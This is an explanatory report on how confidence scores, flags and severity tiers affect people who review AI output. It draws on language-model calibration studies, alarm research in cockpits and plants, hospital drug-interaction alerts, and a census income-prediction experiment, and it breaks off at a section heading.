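# Confidence scores and severity flags for people who review AI output: designs and evidence

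## What confidence and severity cues are, and when they could help

Confidence and severity cues are marks that software adds to an AI system's output to help reviewers decide where to look. People review AI output in many jobs. For example, radiologists read scans alongside a program's suggestions, translators correct machine drafts, and doctors approve replies that a chatbot has written to patients. Much of the output is right, and reviewers rarely have time to redo the work. Designers add cues in the hope that reviewers will focus their attention on the parts that are wrong.

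A *confidence score* is an estimate of how likely the output is to be correct. It may appear as a percentage, a label such as "low confidence", or a colour. A *flag* is a mark on an item or a span of text, such as a coloured background behind a doubtful sentence. Many flags come from applying a cut-off to a confidence score, for example by marking everything below 70%. A *severity indicator* is a rating, such as "minor" or "critical", of how much harm a problem would cause if it were real.

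The most likely error may not be the most harmful one. Suppose an AI drafts a message to a patient. The greeting has a 90% chance of containing a typing error, which would do 1 unit of harm. The dose has a 3% chance of being wrong, which would do 1,000 units. The expected harm is 0.9 units for the greeting and 30 for the dose, yet a display that ranks by confidence alone would list the dose below the greeting. A label like "high risk" is worse in one respect, because the reader can't tell whether it refers to likelihood or severity.

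### Where confidence numbers come from

The simplest source of confidence scores is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A classifier for mammograms computes a raw score for "cancer" and another for "no cancer", then converts them into probabilities that add up to one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) lists logistic regression and many neural networks among the models that produce such probabilities directly.

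Large language models write free text, so they have no fixed list of answers to assign probabilities to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts methods for estimating a model's confidence into three families, based on the probabilities of the generated words, the model's stated confidence, and the agreement among several answers.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. To score a whole answer, researchers often take the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't score low just because they are long. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give the cube root of 0.36, about 0.71. The score depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the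 answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the prompt used when measuring the probabilities. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Some commercial models do not return token probabilities.

An easier method is to prompt the model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100, which it generates as text like the rest of its reply. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, for models tuned on human feedback, this stated score can be better calibrated than the raw token probabilities. It also reports that the score changes with the wording of the prompt, and that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence.

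Measuring agreement takes more computing because the developer puts the same question to the model several times and checks how closely the answers match. In one version, semantic entropy, software groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes H = −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the probability. If ten equally weighted answers all share one meaning, H is 0; if they split evenly between two meanings, H is about 0.69 with natural logarithms. This method misses mistakes that the model repeats every time. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness, so some researchers compare answers across different models.

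### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often outputs are correct. When calibration is good, about 80% of the items marked 80% are correct. *Discrimination*, which Li and Steyvers call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates correct outputs from incorrect ones.

A perfectly calibrated confidence score can be useless for finding errors. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its display shows 80% on every item. A reviewer with 100 of these items knows that about 20 are wrong, but not which ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point with a constant score of 0.6 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

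The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

Something close to the useless display has occurred in practice. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) asked a small language model to state its confidence in over 10,000 answers, of which about 80% were right. The stated confidence differed from the actual frequency of correct answers by only 0.07 on average, which tied for the best calibration in their comparison. But its discrimination was close to chance, and it took only eight distinct values. They also trained a simple predictor of correctness on the model's internal state. This predictor was much worse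 calibrated, with an average gap of 0.22, but had the best discrimination of any method they tried, with an AUROC of about 0.88. The second score is clearly better for a reviewer, because a developer can repair poor calibration by rescaling the numbers, but rescaling leaves the order of the items unchanged and so cannot create discrimination.

Larger models do better, but unevenly. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected stated confidence from 33 models on multiple-choice exam questions and found AUROCs from 0.498 (chance) to 0.806. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485 on natural science. That run was incomplete, and Cacioli treats the profiles of single models as exploratory, but the result shows how an average can hide a subject where the score carries no information. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found better results for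 some models. Claude Opus 4.6's stated probabilities were spread out and clearly higher for right answers, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's bunched near 25% or above 80% and were the worst calibrated in the test.

Li and Steyvers tested with 110 people online whether better discrimination helps the person who sees the score. Participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and named the most frequent colour. They then saw an AI's answer with its confidence and could revise their own. Four groups each had an AI that was right 66% of the time, and these AIs differed only in their discrimination.

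| AI accuracy | AI discrimination (AUROC) | Human accuracy before advice | Human accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

In the last row, an AI that was right only 55% of the time left people as accurate as the best of the 66% systems, because they could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. Even so, people did not make full use of the score. If the fourth group had followed the AI whenever it was right and otherwise kept their first answers, they would have reached about 84%, assuming those first answers were as accurate on the trials the AI got wrong as on the rest. The software showed participants the correct answer after each trial, so they could learn how reliable the scores were. Reviewers at work seldom get this feedback. The main results are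 final accuracies, with no separate figure for the trials on which the AI was wrong.

### Catch rate, and what overall accuracy hides

That missing figure matters most for a reviewer whose job is to find errors. *Over-reliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting output that is right. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system against other available evidence, is one cause of over-reliance. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer notices and rejects or corrects.

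Overall accuracy combines errors from under-reliance and over-reliance. When most outputs are right, a small drop in under-reliance can outweigh a serious rise in over-reliance. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 outputs are right and 50 are wrong. The reviewer corrects every error they catch and introduces an error into every right output they reject.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
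| Errors caught, of 50 | 20 | 16 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 950 | 30 | 10 |
| Final accuracy | 94.0% | 95.6% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 32% |

The flags made the reviewer less suspicious of unflagged items. Most of those items were right, so accuracy rose, but four more errors got past the reviewer. A study that reported only final accuracy would make the flags look like a success.

### A break-even point for flags

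Whether flags raise the catch rate depends on four quantities. Let b be the share of errors that a reviewer catches without flags. Once flags exist, let h be the share caught among flagged errors and u the share caught among unflagged errors. Let f be the share of all errors that carry a flag. The catch rate with flags is then

f·h + (1 − f)·u

and, provided that h is larger than u, this exceeds b only if

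f > (b − u) / (h − u).

The fraction divides the vigilance that reviewers lose on unflagged items by the gap that the flag creates between marked and unmarked errors.

In this example with invented numbers, a reviewer catches 40% of errors without flags (b = 0.4). With flags, the reviewer catches 80% of flagged errors (h = 0.8) and 20% of unflagged ones (u = 0.2). Flags help only if the system flags more than a threshold share of the errors, here 0.2/0.6 or one third, which is between 16 and 17 errors out of 50. Without flags, the reviewer catches 20 of the 50. If the system flags 30, the reviewer catches 24 of those and 4 of the other 20, for a total of 28. If it flags only 10, the reviewer catches 8 of those and 8 of the other 40, for a total of 16, which is fewer than without flags.

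The result is sensitive to u. If reviewers checked unflagged items as carefully as before, u would equal b, the threshold would be zero, and even a weak flagging system could only help. If u were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the system would have to flag about 43% of errors to break even.

There is good reason to expect u to fall below b. *Computer-aided detection* software marks suspicious areas on medical images. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes how a mark draws people's search to one area and cuts it short elsewhere, so that they miss a cancer when the mark is in the wrong place. The effect depends on what people are told about the software and when they see the marks. *The message matters* reports that people searched more thoroughly when experimenters described the software as less accurate. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to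 find low prevalence cancers*, participants who searched the image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers in total, with no increase in false alarms. They missed 11% of correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% when the marks were there from the start. Showing the marks late therefore lowered h slightly, but participants more than made up for this by finding more of the other cancers.

The spell-checker is an older, everyday example. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported a study in which 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter, half of them using Microsoft Word's red and green underlining. Without the software, students with higher verbal test scores made 5 errors on average and those with lower scores made 12.3. With it, the averages were 16 and 17. The groups were very small, and u can't be calculated from these totals because they don't separate errors that the software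 had underlined from errors it had missed. Still, the increase in errors was larger among students with higher verbal scores, as one would expect if the underlining replaced their own reading.

b can be lower than the invented 40%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

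The formula ignores flags on correct outputs, which take reviewers' time and may lead them to dismiss flags, lowering h. It also counts all errors equally. For a severity indicator, f should be the share of total harm that comes from flagged errors, so a system that flags few errors can pass the test if it flags the dangerous ones.

### Why confident and subtle errors go unflagged

A *confident error* is a wrong output to which the AI assigns high confidence, so a confidence display doesn't flag it. Every such error lowers f. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) measured how common these errors are by asking flagship models from six companies questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. When the models had the full folder to search, including irrelevant papers, they gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence. The confidence was 80 or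 above for 120 of these (72%) and below 50 for 15 (9%). Flagging answers below 50 would have caught 9% of the errors, and flagging answers below 80 would have caught 28%, still short of the invented one-third threshold. Both figures rely on the original automatic grader, which marked some right answers wrong. Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers at 80 or above falls to about half, so flagging answers below 80 would put f near 50%, above the threshold.

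The models also differed a great deal. Sánchez gives counts by confidence band for two of them, again under the original grader. By those counts, a cut-off at 90 would have flagged 37 answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, including 14 of its 23 wrong answers. It would have flagged 5 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, including 4 of its 26 wrong answers. So with the same display and cut-off, f is about 61% for Fable 5 and 15% for GPT-5.6-sol.

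How a confidence score is produced matters as much as the model. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, flagging answers with a stated confidence below 0.5 would have caught only about a tenth of the wrong ones, judging by the accuracy figures they report. Applying the same cut-off to the trained predictor's scores would have caught around four fifths of the wrong answers, but would also have flagged about a quarter of the right ones. The experiment covered one small model, tested almost entirely on questions whose answers were in a supplied passage, and the predictor did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question.

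A higher cut-off raises f but also flags more correct answers. Yona and colleagues report that published AUROCs for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If the software flagged those answers for review instead, the reviewer would recheck more than half of the correct work. The share is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and becomes negligible only from about 0.95.

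Subtle errors are harder still, because a wrong answer that resembles a right one tends to get a similar score. When Kim and Kang supplied models with plausible wrong answers, the models' stated confidence barely distinguished them from correct ones. Subtle errors are also harder for a separate AI checker to flag. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in scientific papers and found that most systems detected blatant errors more often than subtle ones, though the best still found 57 to 73% of the subtlest. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Omissions are awkward to highlight even when a system detects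 them, because there is no text to mark. Neither result shows what a human reviewer would have done with the flags, and Litvak did not count false alarms.

Better models do not automatically make errors easier to flag. Cacioli compared successive models on the same questions and found that Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the items its predecessor had got wrong with high confidence. But on the 32 items that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was 90.8. Claude Opus 4.7 got 31 items wrong that Opus 4.1 had got right, with an average confidence of 71.5, so a cut-off has a much better chance of catching them. Fewer errors is a gain, but a reviewer who works with a model like Gemma will see few errors, nearly all of them unflagged, and will be used to trusting unflagged output.

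### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law will soon require the kind of support for human oversight that these cues are meant to provide. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively, with interface tools as part of the design. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to detect and address anomalies and to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* guide lists dashboard warnings as one way to meet the first requirement. By the arithmetic above, such warnings can worsen automation bias, and Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate that would reveal the problem. *How to Test for Compliance with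 Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects compliance tests to range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, set new dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives. Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

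## Graded alarms in cockpits and prescribing systems

Pilots, plant operators and doctors worked with automatic warnings decades before people began reviewing chatbot answers. Software in cockpits and control rooms monitors for faults, and hospital software checks each new prescription against a list of drugs that interact badly. In both settings most alerts pointed to no real problem and people learned to ignore them, so designers tried to regain their attention by grading the alerts. Aviation and control-room researchers graded them mainly by likelihood, much as a confidence score does, while hospitals graded them mainly by severity.

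In this research, the alarm is the automated system whose errors people have to catch. It can give a *false alarm*, an alert when there is no fault, or *miss* a fault by staying silent. The closest equivalents of the catch rate are the share of real faults that the operator acts on and the share of false alarms that the operator recognizes as false.

### Why people stop answering alarms

An alarm system gives an alert when a reading, such as a temperature or the distance to another aircraft, passes a threshold. Readings from normal operation overlap with readings from real faults, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, distinguish the sensitivity of cockpit traffic alerts, which is the same idea as discrimination in a confidence score, from their threshold, which sets the balance between misses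 and false alerts. Designers of safety-critical systems usually choose a low threshold, because they fear a missed fault more than a false alarm.

When faults are rare, a low threshold produces mostly false alarms even if the sensor is good. Suppose a system takes 100,000 readings, of which 100 come from real faults, and it gives an alert for 95% of the faults and 5% of the normal readings. The operator gets 95 true alerts and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alerts are real. Engineers call this share the *positive predictive value*. In working alarm systems it is often below 30%.

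After enough false alarms, people respond more slowly or stop responding. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*, and hospital staff call a closely related problem *alert fatigue*. Many people answer alarms at about the rate that the alarms are real, so if about half are real, they answer about half. This is a poor strategy for people who can't otherwise tell which alarms are real, because they will ignore true ones as often as false ones. Others answer nearly all alarms or nearly none. In one laboratory test, the share of participants who answered nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the positive predictive value rose from 50% to 90%. When the positive predictive value fell below 40%, many more participants ignored almost all alarms.

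### Alarms that state a likelihood

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a "likelihood alarm display", in which different levels of alert stand for different probabilities of a real problem. Participants did a tracking task while also judging whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to the likelihood of a signal. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such displays can improve how people divide attention between tasks and do not necessarily add to their mental load. The evidence was thin, though, because there were only four participants and the graded display beat a simple alarm only when the workload was high.

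Later designs usually keep the original low threshold and add a higher one. A reading between the two produces an amber warning, and a reading above both produces a red alarm. The total number of alerts stays the same, but most red alarms are true, so operators have good reason to obey them. Most amber warnings are false, so operators can ignore them or check them when they have time.

A Berlin experiment tested this reasoning with 60 paid participants who ran a simulated chemical plant. They had to work out how much of each chemical to order, with 15 seconds per order and 1.5 points for each correct one. Meanwhile, every eight seconds, an automatic inspector assessed a container of the finished product. Half of the participants had an inspector with only a green light and a red one, and the other half had one with an additional amber light for "possibly" faulty. Participants could click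 to repair a container, and lost 2 points for each needless repair and each faulty container they let through. Half of each group also had a "check" button, which opened a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

Both versions of the inspector gave 68 alerts for every 100 containers. In the graded version, 16 of these alerts were red, and 14 of the 16 were correct. About 30 containers in 100 were faulty, so around 15 of the 52 amber alerts were also correct and one faulty container got a green light.

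Among participants without a check button, those with the simple alarm answered about 67% of alerts. Those with the graded alarm answered 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings, and they made significantly fewer wrong decisions. But the score for wrong decisions combined needless repairs with missed faults, so it does not show whether people caught more faults. The response rates allow an estimate of that, because these participants had only the light to go on and so must have answered true and false alerts of the same colour at about the same rate.

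| Estimated repairs per 100 containers | Simple alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, strong signal (of 14) | 9 | 14 |
| Faulty, weak signal (of 15) | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty, no alert (of 1) | 0 | 0 |
| All faulty containers (of 30) | 19 | 19 |
| Intact containers (of 70) | 26 | 13 |

By this estimate, grading the alarm halved needless repairs but did not help people catch more faults. With the simple alarm, people repaired about two thirds of the faulty containers whether the signal was strong or weak. With the graded alarm, they repaired nearly all of the faulty containers with strong signals but less than a third of those with weak ones. Operators using a graded alarm therefore miss more of the real faults behind weak warnings. For someone reviewing AI output, those faults are the errors that the software rates as probably fine, which are likely to include subtle errors.

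When participants had a check button, those with the simple alarm checked 92% of the red lights and made repairs without checking for only 1%. Those with the graded alarm checked amber lights just as often, but obeyed 63% of the red ones without checking. Both groups made far fewer wrong decisions than people without the button, and did not differ from each other. Grading saved participants time, which they spent filling more chemical orders. A check in this experiment took a moment and removed all doubt, whereas checking a claim in an AI's summary against its sources can take much longer and still leave the reviewer unsure. The experimenters reported checks only for red and amber lights, so it is unknown how often participants checked green ones.

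The same laboratory later tested whether more levels would help. It gave 60 students a similar task without a check button and told them exactly how reliable each level was. One group had a simple alarm with a low threshold (43% of alerts real), and a second had a simple alarm with a high threshold (69% real). A third group had an amber warning that was real 29% of the time and a red alarm that was real 88% of the time. The fourth group had the same red alarm and two grades of warning, real 18% and 50% of the time.

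Users of the simple alarm with the high threshold missed clearly fewer faults than the other users, even though their alarm signaled fewer faults than any other. They responded to almost every alarm. The published settings imply that the alarm signaled about 22 of every 30 faults, so its users caught about 73%. A low threshold would signal 29 of the 30, but people who responded to only 67% of the alerts, as in the earlier experiment, would catch about 19. In the break-even formula, the higher threshold lowered f, the share of errors with a flag, but raised h, the share of flagged errors that people catch, by more than enough to make up for it.

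The alarm with one grade of warning did not reduce missed faults compared with the simple low-threshold alarm, which fits the estimate in the table. Adding another grade helped people tell real faults from false alerts, though less than the simple high-threshold alarm did. Ten of the 14 people analysed in that group ignored the weakest warnings, and half of the group treated the stronger warnings just like alarms, in effect turning the graded alarm into a simple one with a high threshold.

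A high threshold may not suit every alarm. In this experiment, eight faults in 30 passed under a green light that nobody questioned, which might be tolerable in quality control but not in a cockpit. Faults were also far more common than in most real plants. Graded alerts don't always help with divided attention, either. Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage for them in their cockpit study, although the alert levels there represented the distance between aircraft, which is not quite the same as the likelihood of a real conflict.

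### Showing pilots a changing confidence

A decision aid can display its confidence in each case and update it as new data arrive, whereas a coloured light has the same average reliability every time it comes on. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested such a display on an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence and a trace of how it had changed over time.

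The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. These reversals are the study's closest equivalent to a catch rate, since a pilot who abandons a failing response has noticed a problem with the diagnosis or the remedy. But the aircraft reacted to a wrong decision within the same flight, which gave the pilots help that most reviewers lack.

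In an earlier experiment on icing aids, Sarter and a co-author tested what happens when the aid is wrong. They compared *status displays*, which describe the icing condition, with *command displays*, which tell the pilot what to do. Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than they did with no aid, and performance suffered most with command displays and unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and the co-author recommended status displays for high-risk work wherever the aid might be wrong. A pilot who gets only a description still has to choose the response, which leaves a moment to doubt the description.

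People who use an automated aid can also miss problems that the aid fails to announce. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment by Skitka and her colleagues in which some participants flew with gauges alone and others with gauges and an automated aid. The experimenters told everyone that the gauges were completely reliable and warned the aided group not to trust the aid completely. Both groups then faced the same events, which were visible on the gauges but not announced by the aid. The aided group was less vigilant and missed more of them. A confidence display does not address this failure, because there is no message to attach it to.

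Even when an aid does give a message, a confidence score can lead people to repeat the aid's mistakes. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 undergraduates simulated radar images for one second each. On most trials, an aid then displayed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that the image contained an enemy target, and these scores were perfectly calibrated. The students decided whether a target was there and learned at once whether they were right.

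| Displayed confidence | False reports of a target, clear images | False reports of a target, poor images |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 36% | 57% |
| 25% | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 40% | 58% |
| 75% | 63% | 81% |

These percentages refer only to images with no target, so the bottom row covers the cases in which a high score was misleading. With clear images, students correctly rejected 37% of these, compared with 64% of empty images when they had no aid. Low scores led students to miss more real targets. The averages that Spain and Bliss report imply that, in clear images, students found about 81% of the real targets marked 75% but only about 59% of those marked 25%.

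The students were sensible to lean towards a calibrated score. By the same averages, they were right about 70% of the time at both the highest and the lowest score. Someone who ignored the images and answered "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25% would have been right 75% of the time, but would have caught none of the aid's errors.

Telling students that the aid was advanced made false reports more common. Spain and Bliss described it to some students as highly advanced and to others as obsolete, though it performed identically for both groups. When the images were poor and the score was 50%, students with the "advanced" aid falsely reported a target 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the others. At a score of 75%, the rates were 87% and 74%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

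### Drug alerts sorted by severity

Two drugs interact when one changes the effect of the other. Some interactions can kill, while others require only an extra blood test or no action. Prescribing software compares each order with the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if any pair is on its list of interactions. Severity tiers sort these pairs by how much harm they can do.

The best-known evidence for tiers comes from Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*. They examined a year of alert records, from February 2004 to February 2005, at two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for interactions. One hospital had three tiers. Its software blocked the most dangerous combinations outright, which is called a *hard stop*. A moderately severe alert interrupted doctors but allowed them to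 override it, and the mildest alerts gave information without interrupting. At the other hospital, as a slide in AHRQ's *Impact of Tiering on Inpatient DDI Alerts* (2007) notes, every alert interrupted the doctor in the same way. (AHRQ is the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.)

| | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Accepted, overall | 29% | 10% |
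| Accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% is the least informative number in the table, because doctors at the tiered hospital had to accept the most severe alerts. These alerts were also rare. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) puts them at 0.2% of the total, which would be about 60 in the year. The 34% at the other hospital is more troubling, because doctors there overrode two thirds of the warnings about the most dangerous combinations.

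The moderately severe alerts make a fairer comparison, because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors at the tiered hospital accepted nearly three times as many. Another slide from the conference talk, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that they had less alert fatigue because they were interrupted less often, which left them more patient with the remaining alerts. If so, much of the benefit came from silencing the mildest alerts, and the label "moderately severe" may have contributed little.

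A comparison of two hospitals is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, which would assign many doctors or wards to tiered or untiered alerts by chance, so that other differences between the groups would tend to even out. This comparison had only one hospital with tiered alerts and one with untiered alerts. The two used different ordering systems and may also have had different patients, staff and habits of dealing with alerts. Any of these could have produced part of the gap. The large number of alerts does not solve the problem, because all 71,350 came from the same two hospitals.

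Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston changed its prescribing software in May 2015, which allows a comparison within one institution. Until then, its outpatient clinics used a system built in-house, with hard stops for the worst drug combinations and silent notices for the mildest. The hospital then moved to a commercial system from Epic, in which every interaction alert interrupted the doctor and the tiers differed only in colour, icon and label. Doctors saw the alerts in a batch when they signed their orders, and could dismiss the whole batch with one click.

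Interruptions for drug interactions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell to 8.4% from 100%, which was again the result of a hard stop. Acceptance of medium alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. The new system had a longer list of interactions, many of them unimportant, and doctors may have been right to override those. But acceptance also fell for drug pairs that both systems flagged. For example, acceptance of alerts about combining the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach medicine omeprazole fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

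Nine months later the hospital switched off the mildest tier, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for medium ones. Alert fatigue therefore explained only a small part of the earlier collapse, at least in the short run (doctors who have stopped trusting a system may need time to start again). The more likely causes are that the alerts came late, that a single click dismissed everything, and that a severe alert required no more of the doctor than a trivial one. A coloured severity badge on AI output has the same weakness if the reviewer can approve a "critical" item as easily as a "minor" one.

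Hard stops can also be dangerous, because they force people to accept wrong warnings along with correct ones. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* reports a randomized trial by Brian Strom and colleagues of a drug alert that was almost impossible to override. The alert changed prescribing very effectively, but it delayed treatment for four patients who needed the drug immediately. For those patients, the right response was to reject the alert.

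### Accepted alerts and useful alerts

Acceptance rates can mislead in both directions, because doctors are often right to override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) examined 38,409 alerts that one teaching hospital's software had classed as "very severe". Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and saw a need to recommend something in only 3.2% of the cases they reviewed. About half of all the alerts were for one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The top severity level had filled up with warnings that rarely mattered, which gave doctors reason to ignore it, as frequent false alarms do with an ungraded alarm.

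*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022) found a similar proportion of useful alerts in general practice. Only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The remaining alerts were irrelevant to the patient or concerned a problem the doctor was already managing.

A severity tier cannot fix this, because it is based on the combination of drugs and not on the patient. Two drugs that both disturb the heart's rhythm get the same rating for someone with a normal heart trace as for someone with a dangerous one. *Comparison of a basic and an advanced pharmacotherapy-related clinical decision support system* (2011) ran 4,023 medication orders from a Dutch hospital through a basic system and one that also considered patient characteristics and laboratory results. Two pharmacists judged whether they would act on each alert. They would have acted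 on 5.8% of the basic system's alerts and 17.0% of the advanced system's, almost three times the share, but about five out of six of the advanced system's alerts were still not worth acting on. These percentages don't show how many real problems each system missed.

*Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) compared severity ratings in three drug-interaction databases and called for a universal way of classifying them. It recommends that only high-severity interactions interrupt the doctor, and that the software take account of age, kidney and liver problems, and relevant genes. Clinicians can also disagree about which alerts to drop. When 24 of them judged 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts, no alert got unanimous support for being switched off across the hospital, and the most votes any alert got was 13.

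Even well-chosen severity levels only rank the flagged items and give a reviewer no information about the rest. A comparison of hospital systems in several countries checked for alerts on 15 high-priority kinds of drug interaction. Two American systems had alerts for all 15, a Korean and a British system for 11, and a Belgian one for 9. A doctor using the Belgian system could have followed every alert and still had no warning of the other six kinds. A likelihood display can do slightly better. Sorkin and colleagues gave theirs two levels of "no alert", one less certain than the other, so the absence of an alert still gave some information. Severity levels can't do this, because software has to identify a problem before it can rate the harm.

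## Income prediction: confidence scores changed trust but not accuracy

The alarms in the last section sounded only when software suspected a fault. Many AI systems instead give a recommendation on every case, and a person decides whether to accept it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether a confidence score improves that decision. The score affected when people trusted the AI, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Later researchers have tried to work out why.

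### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Participants read profiles from the 1994 census and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. Beside each attribute was a number showing how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000.

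After 20 practice profiles, each participant judged 40 more. They made their own prediction first, then saw information from an AI model and chose whether to keep their answer or use the model's. They then learned whether they and the model had been right. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

The experiment varied three things. Half of the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the model being correct "N times out of 10" on similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the decision over to the model without seeing its prediction. Half worked with a model that used all eight attributes, and half with one that they knew ignored marital status. Each of the eight combinations (a 2×2×2 design) had nine participants.

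The 40 profiles included eight from each of five bands of model confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. This gave participants many more low-confidence cases than they would normally see, and lowered the model's accuracy from about 84% to 75%. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time.

Showing the score made people switch to the AI more often (p = .035), mainly when the AI's confidence was above 80%. Between 50% and 80% the score made little difference, though people seemed slightly less willing to switch when confidence was below 60%. Without the score, they switched at about the same rate at every confidence level. The difference between these two patterns was significant (p < .001) and appeared even among participants who could not see the model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues call this *trust calibration*, meaning that people trust the AI more in cases where it is more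 reliable.

Final accuracy, however, did not improve significantly. Zhang and colleagues had expected people with the AI to be more accurate than the AI alone when its confidence was low, but this did not happen. They do not report the catch rate, but the design gives a rough idea of where the errors were. A well-calibrated model would make about ten errors in the 40 profiles, 6.4 of them below 70% confidence and only 1.6 above 80%. Low scores therefore marked most of the errors, so f, the share of errors marked in the break-even formula, was high. The problem was probably that h, the share of marked errors that people could catch, was low.

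The software also accepted a participant's first answer as final if it matched the AI's displayed prediction. Someone who had made the same mistake as the AI therefore got no chance to reconsider, however low the confidence score was.

A second, much smaller experiment replaced the score with an explanation. Nine new participants saw a bar chart of how much each attribute had raised or lowered the model's estimate. They switched to the AI about equally often at all confidence levels, like people who had seen neither a score nor an explanation, and their accuracy did not improve. They could have spotted a doubtful prediction by noticing that the bars nearly cancelled out, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that they looked instead at whether the main reason was sensible. That reason was often marital status, which looked just as sensible when the model was unsure. With nine people in each group,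 this is weak evidence about explanations in general.

### Why distrusting the right cases did not help

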